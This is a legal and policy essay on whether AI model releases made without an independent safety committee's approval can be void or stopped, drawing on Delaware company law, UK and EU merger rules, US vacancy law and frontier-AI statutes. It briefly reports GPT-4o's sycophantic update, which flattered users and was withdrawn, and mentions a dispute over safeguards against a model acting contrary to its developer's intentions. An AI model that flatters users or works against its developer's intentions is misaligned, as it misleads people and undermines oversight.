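The argument that a release is void is stronger if the for-profit company's directors approved it themselves. If emails showed that they had ignored the SSC to meet a sales target, they would have broken the charter's rule that they consider only the mission on safety issues, as well as a contract. An opponent could then cite the language in *Moelis* on acts contrary to basic principles of fiduciary law. Laster argues that breaches of fiduciary duty, even in bad faith, make an act voidable, not void. His view is more persuasive because Delaware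 law lets companies cure many such breaches through disclosure and a vote, but the Supreme Court's wording leaves some room for disagreement.

California's attorney general can also enforce the memorandum, an agreement with the nonprofit that neither party can end without the other's written consent. The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes about it. None of its terms voids a release that the SSC did not approve, so a breach would have to lead to some other remedy.

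### A charter clause that declares unapproved releases void

Suppose Larch's directors and stockholders want the strongest possible rule, so they amend the charter to forbid any external deployment without the safety committee's prior consent and to declare any unapproved deployment void. A year later, the chief executive releases a model without asking the committee.

The committee would have a respectable argument that the decision was void. The charter expressly prohibited it, so nobody could infer the authority to make it. Delaware's Supreme Court has also increasingly insisted on holding companies and investors to the terms they chose. Larch's stockholders chose the word "void", and a court that treated the release as merely voidable would give them less than the charter provides.

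The argument probably fails. Larch had a lawful way to release the model, section 124 prevents an act from being invalid only because the company lacked the power to do it, and sections 204 and 205 allow companies to cure even void acts. The legislature has also rejected incurable voidness for LLCs, where freedom of contract is widest. A court would most likely hold that the release was voidable, or void but open to ratification. The difference would matter little if the committee objected promptly, but much more if it waited, because delay is a defence only if the act is voidable.

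The clause would still be worth having because it would bind the full board, which could repeal a mere resolution, and because the chief executive could not plausibly claim to have had authority for the release. Larch could make the clause harder to remove by requiring a very large majority of stockholders, or the consent of a special class of shares, for any amendment. Larch could also name the committee as the only body able to ratify an unapproved release, to avoid a dispute over whether the rest of the board could.

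OpenAI could get some of the same benefits by writing the SSC's contract into the for-profit company's charter. If the provision were one of the rights attached to the nonprofit's special shares, the company could not weaken it without the nonprofit's written approval. The nonprofit would also have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a material reduction in those rights. The memorandum currently requires only "advance notice" of changes to the SSC's authority, with no minimum period.

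## Laws that require approval, and what they do to unapproved acts

A charter clause that declares unapproved releases void would probably fail under Delaware law, but a statute could make them void. Britain, the European Union and the United States each have a law under which the legal effect of certain acts depends on approval. These laws cover company takeovers and officials who temporarily fill vacant government posts. They offer models for a rule on AI releases and some evidence of what happens when people break such rules.

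### Void until validated

Under section 13 of Britain's *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a notifiable acquisition "completed without the approval of the Secretary of State is void". An acquisition is notifiable if the buyer gains enough control, such as more than a quarter of the shares or votes, over a business in one of 17 sensitive areas, which include artificial intelligence, defence and civil nuclear power. An investor may need a minister's approval to buy a large stake in a British AI developer, but the developer does not need such approval to release a model.

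An acquisition is also void if the minister approved it on conditions and the buyer did not follow them when completing it. But the UK Government explains that the parties can apply to rectify an acquisition that is "void in law". Under section 15 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, the minister has six months after learning of an unapproved acquisition to call it in for a full review or issue a validation notice. The law treats a validated acquisition as if the minister had approved it before completion.

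Section 16 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets anyone "materially affected" by an unapproved acquisition being void apply for validation. Once the minister accepts an application, officials have 30 working days to call in the acquisition or validate it. The minister can reject an incomplete application but must give reasons in writing.

Suppose Parliament applied the same rules to AI models, and Larch released one without approval. A hospital that had built its appointment system on the model could itself apply to have the release validated, even if Larch's managers preferred to keep quiet. If the minister agreed, the release would count as approved from its first day.

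The UK government received 1,324 notifications under the National Security and Investment Act in the year to March 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). These included 42 applications for retrospective validation, down from 55 a year earlier. The government's own monitoring found 42 possible offences of completing an acquisition without approval. White & Case's *UK FDI* reports 43, and gives the maximum penalty as £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher. The government has imposed no penalties since the Act took effect in January 2022, and in the latest year it asked the companies only for assurances that they would comply in future.

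Voidness therefore serves mainly to bring the parties back for review. That review appears to be more than a formality. Two of the year's nine final orders, which block an acquisition or attach conditions to it, came from applications for retrospective validation. About 5% of these applications ended in an order, compared with 0.4% of all notified acquisitions. The numbers are too small to establish that officials treat late applicants more strictly, and buyers who don't seek approval first may have riskier deals. But the numbers don't suggest that a minister will approve a deal just because it is already complete.

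### Illumina and Grail

The European Union (2004) took a less absolute approach in its Merger Regulation. Under Article 7, companies may not complete a large merger or takeover until the European Commission clears it. If they complete it early, its validity depends on the Commission's later decision and remains uncertain until then. In the regulation's 1989 predecessor, the European Union explained this restraint by the need to protect the validity of transactions "as much as necessary" in the interests of legal certainty.

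Three other features of the regulation would matter in a law on AI releases:

- Shares that people trade on a stock exchange keep their validity, unless the buyer and seller knew or ought to have known that the deal broke the rule.
- The Commission normally has 25 working days for a first review and 90 more for an in-depth one. If it misses the deadline, the deal counts as cleared. Silence therefore means no at the start and yes at the end.
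- The Commission can revoke a clearance that a company obtained by deceit. If Larch's managers hid a failed safety test from an approving body, a similar clause would let the body withdraw its consent.

The best-known breach of the waiting rule involved two American companies, Illumina and Grail. In September 2020 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, announced plans to buy Grail, which was developing blood tests to detect cancer early. Grail's rivals needed machines like Illumina's, and the Commission feared that Illumina would cut them off or treat them worse. Grail had no revenue anywhere, so the deal fell below the EU and national thresholds for review. The Commission invited national authorities to refer the deal anyway. France did, and five other countries joined it.

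The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188* (2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 August 2021 | Illumina announces that it has completed the purchase, during the Commission's in-depth review |
| 29 October 2021 | The Commission orders the companies to stay separate |
| 6 September 2022 | The Commission prohibits the deal |
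| 12 July 2023 | The Commission fines Illumina about €432 million and Grail €1,000 |
| 12 October 2023 | The Commission orders Illumina to dispose of Grail |
| 24 June 2024 | Illumina makes Grail an independent listed company and keeps 14.5% of it |
| 3 September 2024 | The EU's Court of Justice annuls the decisions that had brought the deal before the Commission |
| 6 September 2024 | The Commission withdraws six of its own decisions, including the fine and the order to unwind |

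Illumina still owned Grail in practice despite the doubt over the deal's validity, so the Commission had to order it to run Grail separately, avoid exchanging confidential information, keep the business viable and prepare for a sale. The separation was complete 34 months after the purchase. Illumina was also under pressure from American competition authorities, who were trying to undo the deal.

Illumina also went ahead despite the doubt. According to Willkie (2023), the Commission found that Illumina had compared the likely fine with the fee it would owe if the deal collapsed, and had considered what it might earn by completing early even if it later had to give up Grail. But Illumina believed the Commission had no jurisdiction, so it had less reason to fear any sanction than a company that expected to lose in court.

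The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with Illumina about jurisdiction. Its *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024) summarises the judgment, which held that national authorities could not refer a deal they had no power to review themselves. The judges called notification thresholds an important guarantee of foreseeability and legal certainty, because companies must be able to work out easily whether they need approval.

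The waiting rule had therefore never applied to this deal, but nobody could be sure of that for three years. Grail had been independent for ten weeks when the court ruled, and the Commission's withdrawal of its decisions did not reunite the companies. Grail sued the Commission on 1 April 2026 (Crofts, 2026, *Grail seeks EU damages, costs over illegal veto on Illumina deal*) and is seeking €33 million plus interest (MLex, *Grail seeks €33m in compensation from EU over Illumina deal*).

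### Acts that nobody may ratify

Some American officials, including the chief federal prosecutor in each district, need the Senate's consent to take office. When such a post falls vacant, a government employee can generally fill it temporarily only under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 (Congressional Research Service, *The Vacancies Act*, 2025). Temporary service is usually limited to 210 days, with extensions while the Senate considers a nominee.

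The penalty for breaking these rules is harsher than under the British or European law. Under section 3348, which appears in govinfo's *§ 3346. Time limitation*, an action by someone who unlawfully performs the office's functions has "no force or effect" and "may not be ratified". A U.S. Senate report on an earlier version of the bill described the same two consequences. If the head of a department could ratify such actions afterwards, a president could leave an unconfirmed favourite in office indefinitely and that person's actions could still be made valid.

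The rule applies to few actions, however, because it covers only functions that a statute or regulation requires that officer, and nobody else, to perform. If the officer could have delegated a task, an unlawful officeholder's work on it may still be valid. The Act also exempts several offices from the rule, including inspectors general and the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board.

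Alina Habba's time as acting US attorney for New Jersey illustrates how little may change when an appointment is unlawful. JURIST's *Third Circuit disqualifies Trump lawyer Habba from serving as acting US attorney* (2025) reports that an appeals court upheld her disqualification from two prosecutions because her appointment broke the vacancies law. The trial judge had concluded that her actions since 1 July 2025 "may be declared void", in an opinion that FindLaw reproduces. Yet the ruling did not stop the criminal cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Defeat on NJ Prosecutor Pick Doesn’t Derail Criminal Cases*. The narrow definition probably helps explain this, since ordinary federal prosecutors can bring and conduct most cases without a lawfully appointed US attorney.

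In August 2026, the Second Circuit similarly held in *Office of the New York State Attorney General v. United States* that John Sarcone, who had led the federal prosecutors' office in northern New York, had not validly served as acting US attorney.

A legislature that copied this rule for AI would have to give the independent committee alone the power to approve releases. If the chief executive could also approve releases, or the committee could delegate its decision to management, the ban on ratification would rarely apply.

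### What the laws on frontier models require

None of the main EU and US laws on frontier models voids a release for lack of approval. Most require disclosure, and a few also require audits or give a regulator powers after release.

| Law or scheme | What it requires | Effect of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and disclosure to regulators | The Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall, and can impose fines |
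| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A decision on acceptable risk, and oversight of it | None on the release directly, but weaker evidence of compliance with the Act |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure, and compliance with the developer's own framework | Civil penalty |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure, and compliance with the developer's own framework | Civil penalty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure and safety audits | Enforcement against the developer, with no known effect on a release's validity |
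| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Rules for those who audit or verify AI | No known effect on a release |
| Federal review of June 2026 (voluntary) | Government examination before release, if the developer agrees | None |

The EU AI Act comes closest to giving someone outside the company power over the release itself, but it doesn't require the developer to get the European Commission's consent first. The developer of a general-purpose AI model that poses a "systemic risk" must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

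Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the developer of a model already on the market comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can hold talks with the developer first and make any resulting commitments legally binding. A developer that ignores a request can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

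Article 93 works more like a veto than an approval right, because a model stays on the market until the Commission acts. The Commission's power to act also does not depend on whether the developer followed its own procedures. If OpenAI released a model without its Safety and Security Committee's approval, the Commission would need another ground for intervening, such as a serious risk or a breach of the Act.

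The EU's code of practice describes one way to comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks a developer to set criteria for acceptable risk, and to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks meet them. Otherwise the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. The chapter also asks the developer to make somebody responsible for overseeing how it manages these risks, such as a board committee or a suitable independent body, and to provide the necessary resources. The overseer does not have to approve releases, so a developer could follow the code with a committee that reviews the process every quarter and never votes on a model.

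Developers can decline to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Meta did. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A signatory that released a model against its own criteria for acceptable risk would find it harder to show that it had complied with the EU AI Act and might be fined, but the release would still be valid.

### SB 53 and the release of GPT-5.3-Codex

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use one extensively inside the company. The developer decides most of what the framework says. If it breaks its own framework,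 only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 thus turns a company's promise to the public into a legal duty, although a breach does not stop or invalidate a release. An early dispute showed how much the wording of a promise can matter in deciding whether a company has broken it. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against such a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. It said OpenAI had released the model without them and had therefore broken SB 53.

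OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only if a model combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work independently for long periods. It accepted that the wording was ambiguous. It had no definitive test of that independence, but its indirect tests suggested the model lacked it. Not For Private Gain cites the dispute as a reason to question whether OpenAI follows its framework, but does not decide who was right.

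OpenAI's reading may have been reasonable, but OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence itself and then interpreted it in its own favour, using tests it knew to be inconclusive. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to convince an independent party of that reading before the release. No court is known to have ruled on the claim.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework three months later, and *Not For Private Gain* notes that breaching it exposes the company to penalties under SB 53. The new framework omits the Preparedness Framework's rules that OpenAI stops developing Critical models and that the Safety Advisory Group judges thresholds and safeguards. A future breach of either rule is therefore less likely to be penalized. The Preparedness Framework may still carry some legal weight, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

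This suggests a weakness in laws that enforce a company's own rules. Publishing stricter rules gives a developer more ways to break the law, so it has a reason to publish weaker ones. But OpenAI may just have wanted one document precise enough for regulators in California and Europe. Either way, because the document does not require the Safety and Security Committee's consent, a release without that consent would not by itself violate SB 53.

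### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and broadly follows SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban. The ban would have restricted releases directly, though the developer would still have made the first judgment about whether the risk was reasonable.

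Illinois adds an outside check. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a wave of state laws requires transparency plans and incident reports, and Illinois also requires safety audits. There is no sign that SB 315 requires developers to pass an audit before release, which would be a stricter duty than undergoing one. An auditor's report could still help a board committee or a regulator act later.

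Crowell & Moring reports that new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. AB 1405 covers the auditors' registration and conduct, and SB 813 covers outside organisations that verify the safety of AI systems. These laws may make auditors' findings more trustworthy, but neither appears to require a favourable finding before a developer releases a model.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary federal scheme that lets the government examine frontier models before public release. *Crowell & Moring* links the order to concern about the models' hacking abilities. The later White House Accord is also voluntary. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the Accord's principles, including corporate governance and third-party evaluation. Those principles would leave the final decision with management unless the bill also requires someone else's consent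 before release.

### Whether an unapproved release should be void

If Congress required an independent committee's consent before any major release and declared unapproved releases void, the statute would have to specify which legal acts lose their effect, because declaring a release void would not switch the model off. The obvious candidates are the company's decision, its contracts with customers, and the licences that let other people use published weights.

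If the customer contracts were void, Larch could not enforce its bills and might have to return money it had already received. Under current state laws, it would lose far less. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in an average of $1 million in less than eight minutes. A European fine of 3% of turnover is much harder to ignore, but managers can still weigh it against the profit from an early release, much as Illumina did, whereas making the contracts void would reduce that profit.

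Customers would also help enforce the rule. A bank that wanted to build its customer service on Larch's model would ask for proof of the committee's consent before signing, because the validity of its contract would depend on that consent. Larch's sales staff would then have a reason to press management to get it. This is probably the best argument for voidness, since it doesn't rely on a regulator noticing every breach.

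The rule would also help a part-time committee that reacts slowly, since delay does not make a void decision valid. Management would have to seek validation, so the committee would not have to find lawyers and sue its own company.

The record on takeovers gives these arguments only limited support. In one year, Britain received 1,135 mandatory notifications and its monitoring found about 42 possible failures to obtain approval, so most buyers seem to comply. But British law also makes it an offence to complete a purchase without approval, and it is hard to tell which consequence buyers fear more. Illumina went ahead with its purchase although European law put the validity of the deal in doubt. A developer might likewise deploy a model without approval if it believed the model was below the threshold, or that a rival was about to release something similar.

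Voidness could also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Imagine that 300 hospitals use Larch's model to sort medical scans, unaware that the committee never consented to its release. If their contracts are void, the hospitals no longer owe Larch any fees, but they lose their rights to confidentiality, reliable service and security updates. They might have to replace the model at short notice with a less accurate one.

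A legislature could reduce this harm by borrowing from the EU's exception for stock-exchange trades. Customers who neither knew nor should have known about the missing consent could keep their rights under the contract, while Larch lost its right to payment. This rule would be fairer than making the contract completely void and would keep most of the deterrent effect. It would also be more complicated, because courts would have to decide what each customer should have known.

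A voidness rule would also not always produce clear answers. Lawyers can usually tell whether a buyer has acquired a quarter of a company's shares, but deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold often takes judgment based on incomplete tests. If SB 53 had made non-compliant releases void, every business that used GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to decide what an ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's policy meant. A threshold based on computing power would be easier to apply, but it could miss a dangerous model trained with little computing power. The committee could settle doubtful cases by giving developers a written ruling before release.

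Litigants could exploit any remaining doubt about whether a release was valid. A competitor might ask a court to declare Larch's release void just before a large contract was due for renewal, and a customer who regretted a purchase could search the committee's minutes for a missing vote. *Crowell & Moring* notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. But self-interested suits can also expose unlawful acts. The defendants who challenged Habba's appointment were protecting their own interests, yet they brought an unlawful appointment to court when the administration did not want to. Allowing only the committee, public authorities and affected customers to sue would prevent some abuse, though it would also exclude independent safety groups.

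If a court found that one member of Larch's committee held the seat unlawfully, opponents might challenge every approval that had depended on that member's vote, including approvals of urgent security updates. The vacancies law avoids some of this disruption because it covers few functions. An AI law that gave one committee sole authority over releases would lack that protection unless it preserved decisions made in good faith.

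Requiring approval can also cause delay, though how much depends on how many releases need a full review. British officials took an average of 11 working days to accept a mandatory notification, after which they had up to 30 working days to decide whether to call in the deal for a full review. They called in only 4.4% of the notified acquisitions they reviewed. For called-in deals that ended in a final order, the median time from notification to order was 122 working days, or nearly six months. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly only about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so a review that long could outlast a model's commercial life.

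Exemptions and deadlines would shorten the wait. The European Commission can exempt companies from the waiting rule before or after a deal, and an AI law could allow similar exemptions for releases that repair a dangerous flaw. If silence counted as consent after 30 days, the approving body could not block a model by doing nothing. But a developer could then send a small committee thousands of pages of test results and wait for the deadline to pass.

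Retrospective validation would protect users from an honest mistake about the threshold, but it could encourage managers to release models before seeking approval. Hospitals might depend on a model by the time the committee met, so a refusal would disrupt their work. A ban on ratification would remove that incentive, but it could leave a harmless release permanently void because someone misread a rule. The British approach seems better suited to AI, as long as the committee can still refuse and the developer loses something, such as its revenue from the unapproved period, even if the committee approves the release. Since British officials have never imposed a penalty, a law that left this loss to the approver's discretion might have little effect.

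Any of these rules would give the approving body considerable power. A minister who controlled approvals could favour a political ally's company or demand changes to a model's answers about the government. If the body were a committee inside the developer, whoever chose its members would decide which of the company's deployments were legally valid. A voidness rule would not make those members independent, and it would give a founder or an investor more reason to try to control their appointment.

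The power to refuse therefore needs limits. The Commission intervened against Illumina to protect competition in cancer testing, but it lacked jurisdiction, and the court corrected the error only after the companies had separated. An AI law could require written reasons for a refusal and grant a right to a quick appeal. Without an appeal, a developer facing a hostile committee would have no lawful way to release a safe model.

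## Stopping or undoing an unapproved release

No statute yet makes an unapproved AI release void, so anyone who wants to stop one has to rely on contracts, company law or consumer protection law. They need standing, the right to bring a particular claim, and a court that acts before the model spreads beyond the developer's control. The usual remedy is an injunction, a court order that requires or forbids a particular action.

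### Who could sue

The table lists who could sue if OpenAI released a model without the approval that its contract with the OpenAI Foundation requires. Some of the claims would need a rule that OpenAI's documents may not contain.

| Who could sue | Ground | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI Foundation | Breach of its contract with the company | Injunction or damages |
| California's attorney general | The 2025 memorandum, charity law, consumer protection law | Injunction, and penalties under consumer law |
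| Delaware's attorney general | Charity law, or section 124 | Injunction |
| Any stockholder | Breach of the charter or bylaws | Injunction |
| Any stockholder, on the company's behalf | Directors' failure of oversight | Damages, which go to the company |
| Stockholders with enough shares | Directors' failure to balance interests as a public benefit corporation (PBC) must | Injunction |

The Foundation has the most direct claim, because it is a party to the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its approval right. The harm from a skipped safety review is hard to value in money, so the Foundation would probably seek an injunction rather than damages. A Delaware court grants an injunction before trial if the plaintiff will probably win, would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and would lose more from a refusal than the defendant would from the order. Some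 contracts state that any breach causes irreparable harm, and Delaware courts often accept such clauses. The SSC's contract is unpublished, so it is not publicly known whether it has one.

But the Foundation would have to bring the case, because the SSC is a board committee and not a separate legal person. According to the advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, all but Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, also sit on the for-profit company's board. Most of the people voting on the lawsuit would therefore be directors of the defendant, and some might have approved the release themselves. Kolter and Christiano probably could not sue in the Foundation's place. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court held that being a director does not by itself give someone the right to sue on a company's behalf.

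California's attorney general could act if the Foundation did not. Only he and the nonprofit are parties to the California Attorney General's memorandum, so a court enforcing it would most naturally order the Foundation to use its rights against the for-profit company. The memorandum also reserves all his other rights, including his general powers over charities. He promised not to object to the restructuring on the condition that what OpenAI had told him was accurate. If the SSC had never received an effective approval right, he could argue that this condition was not met, although a court would hesitate to undo a structure that investors and employees have relied on for more than a year. Delaware's attorney general supervises charities incorporated there and could bring a similar case.

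Delaware courts treat a company's charter and bylaws as a contract that stockholders can enforce, and section 124 lets a stockholder seek an injunction when the company exceeds its powers. Neither helps OpenAI's stockholders if the approval right exists only in the Foundation's contract. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no approval right to enforce, but if Anthropic refused to recognise directors the trustees had elected, the trustees could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery for a quick ruling on who sits on the board.

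A PBC's stockholders can sue if its directors breach their balancing duty. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation statute requires the plaintiffs to hold a combined 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. OpenAI is unlisted, and 2% of it was worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation given in SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). At Anthropic, about 18,000 shares would have met the $2 million threshold at the opening price on the first day of trading.

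Winning such a case is harder than qualifying to bring it. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and a person of sound judgment could approve it. A board that read the test results and concluded that an early release would help defenders repair their software would probably meet that standard. On safety issues, OpenAI's charter requires directors to follow the mission instead of balancing interests, so a stockholder might argue that the 2% threshold does not apply to a suit over that rule. No court is known to have considered this argument.

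Stockholders can also sue on the company's behalf over a failure of oversight. These suits are called Caremark claims, after a 1996 Court of Chancery ruling. The plaintiff must show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board or by knowingly ignoring its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it.

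A developer with a safety committee can at least answer a Caremark claim by saying that it had an oversight system. Stockholders would have a stronger argument if the developer released a model over the committee's refusal, because the directors would have to explain why they ignored the warning. These cases take years, so a claim will not stop the release in dispute, though it may make directors more careful about the next one. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and Boeing's stockholders won a ruling that let their oversight claim proceed in September 2021. The directors then settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing.

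### Users and the public

Users and members of the public cannot sue merely because a release lacked approval. They are not parties to the SSC's contract, and under Delaware's statute, a PBC's directors owe no duty to people just because those people have an interest in its public benefit. They would also struggle to enforce California's memorandum. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), businesses had promised the federal government that they would hire disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles. When the businesses broke the promise, the California Supreme Court held that the residents could not sue, because the government had not made the contracts to give them that right.

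A user can still sue over an injury, a broken contract or a misleading statement. The claim depends on what happened to the user, and in most cases it would be just as strong if the committee had approved the release.

Outsiders may also be able to challenge a release under California's Unfair Competition Law, but only if they have lost money or property. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits used the law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to address the harms these models threaten. This may be enough for standing, because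 in a 2023 case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court accepted the cost of staff time spent countering a business practice as a loss of money or property.

The nonprofits may not win, since they are asking a single judge to freeze most of an industry based on past incidents and possible future ones. Their argument also does not depend on whether a release had corporate approval, so if it succeeded, it would stop even a model that an independent committee had unanimously endorsed.

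Florida has asked for something closer to an approval right. It sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that policies should apply to the whole industry. If the judge granted the motion, OpenAI would be subject to outside oversight that no legislature had enacted, and the court would have to decide who provided it.

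### *Musk v. Altman* and California's suit

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He argued that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by moving to a for-profit structure. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit, remove both men from their posts and unwind the restructuring.

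On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury in Oakland unanimously found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He is right that the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a trust, so the ruling is little evidence for or against that accusation. An antitrust part of the case was still unresolved at the time.

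An earlier ruling in the case is more relevant to stopping a release. In March 2025 the same judge declined to block the restructuring before trial because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win, but she offered him an early trial. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, about seven months before the verdict. If Musk had won, the court would have had to undo the restructuring after the company had already issued new shares and made commitments to two states.

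California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, moved faster over the Hugging Face attack. He announced a formal investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena on 1 October and sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. His complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with his office.

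IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants injunctions, the return of money or property, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of about 80 incidents as one violation, the Foundation and the for-profit company would together owe about $400,000. They would owe far more if the court counted each person reached by a misleading statement as a violation. At the lower figure, an injunction that changed how OpenAI tests its models would cost the company much more than the penalties.

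In mid-November the case still consisted of allegations. It concerns testing, and neither the unfair competition claim nor the nuisance claim depends on whether the SSC had approved the tests, so California could win without any court interpreting the committee's approval right.

### Customers who did not know

Even if a court finds that a release decision was invalid inside the company, customers' contracts may still be binding. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company is bound by a person's acts if it has led outsiders to reasonably believe that the person may act for it. A chief executive selling access to the company's main product is a clear example, so a bank that buys access to Larch's model from its chief executive doesn't have to check whether the safety committee approved the release.

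The doctrine does not protect a customer who knew that the approval was missing. Microsoft had its own members on the joint safety board, so it could hardly have claimed ignorance of the board's role in approving GPT-4. Most customers could learn from California's memorandum that OpenAI's committee has an approval right, but not whether the committee had approved a particular model.

EU law protects third parties more strongly. Article 9 of the EU's 2017 company law directive bars a company from relying on internal limits on its directors' powers in disputes with third parties, even if it has published those limits. OpenAI supplies its models in the European Union through an Irish company, so a European customer might keep its contract even if a Delaware court set aside the parent company's release decision.

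Delaware courts are also reluctant to rewrite an innocent party's bargain. In *C&J Energy Services v. City of Miami* (2014), a trial judge had ordered a company that had already agreed to a merger to spend 30 days looking for other buyers. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the order, partly because it took contractual rights from a merger partner that had done nothing wrong. The court added that a judge can order someone to take positive action only after a trial or on undisputed facts.

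A court is therefore more likely to stop Larch from signing new customers than to cancel existing contracts. It could still order Larch to take the model offline. Customers might then claim compensation, unless their contracts let Larch suspend the service, as many software contracts do.

### What a developer can still switch off

OpenAI reversed a release within days in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before the launch. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, so it went ahead. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday,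 which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI describes both the launch and the reversal as its own decisions. An independent committee would have found the testers' doubts useful, but a committee that saw only the favourable scores would probably have approved the update too.

The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 lasted much longer, about 18 days. ChatGPT users could go back to an older version of GPT-4o, but a business that had built a product on Fable 5 would have had to switch to another model or wait. A judge would weigh such disruption before ordering a similar suspension. Both developers could withdraw their models because they had not published the weights.

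The developer has less control when the model runs on a cloud provider's or a customer's systems. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, runs other companies' models in accounts that those companies cannot enter, so a developer needs Amazon's help to withdraw one. If a customer runs the model in its own cloud account, the developer may be able to disable it by refusing to renew a digital licence key. If a hospital or defence agency runs the model on computers with no outside connection, the developer can only ask the operator to delete it, or sue if the contract requires deletion.

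| What is in use | Who can stop it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the developer's servers | The developer | Minutes to a day |
| Model on a cloud provider's or customer's systems | The provider or customer, or the developer if it kept a key | Hours to weeks |
| Published weights | Each person who has a copy | No reliable end |
| Outputs that people have saved or acted on | Each person who has them | No reliable end |
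| Other models trained on the outputs | The owners of those models | Depends on whether a court can reach them |

In 2023, Meta learned how hard it is to recall model weights. In February it gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, a language model. About a week later, somebody posted them on an internet forum in a format that lets users share files directly with one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people continued to exchange them. An injunction would not have solved the problem. It generally binds only the parties, their agents, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not bind someone who independently downloads the file in another country.

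A government order can fail in the same way. In May 2013 the US State Department made the company Defense Distributed remove its plans for a 3D-printed gun from the internet. People had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days, and copies remained available on other sites.

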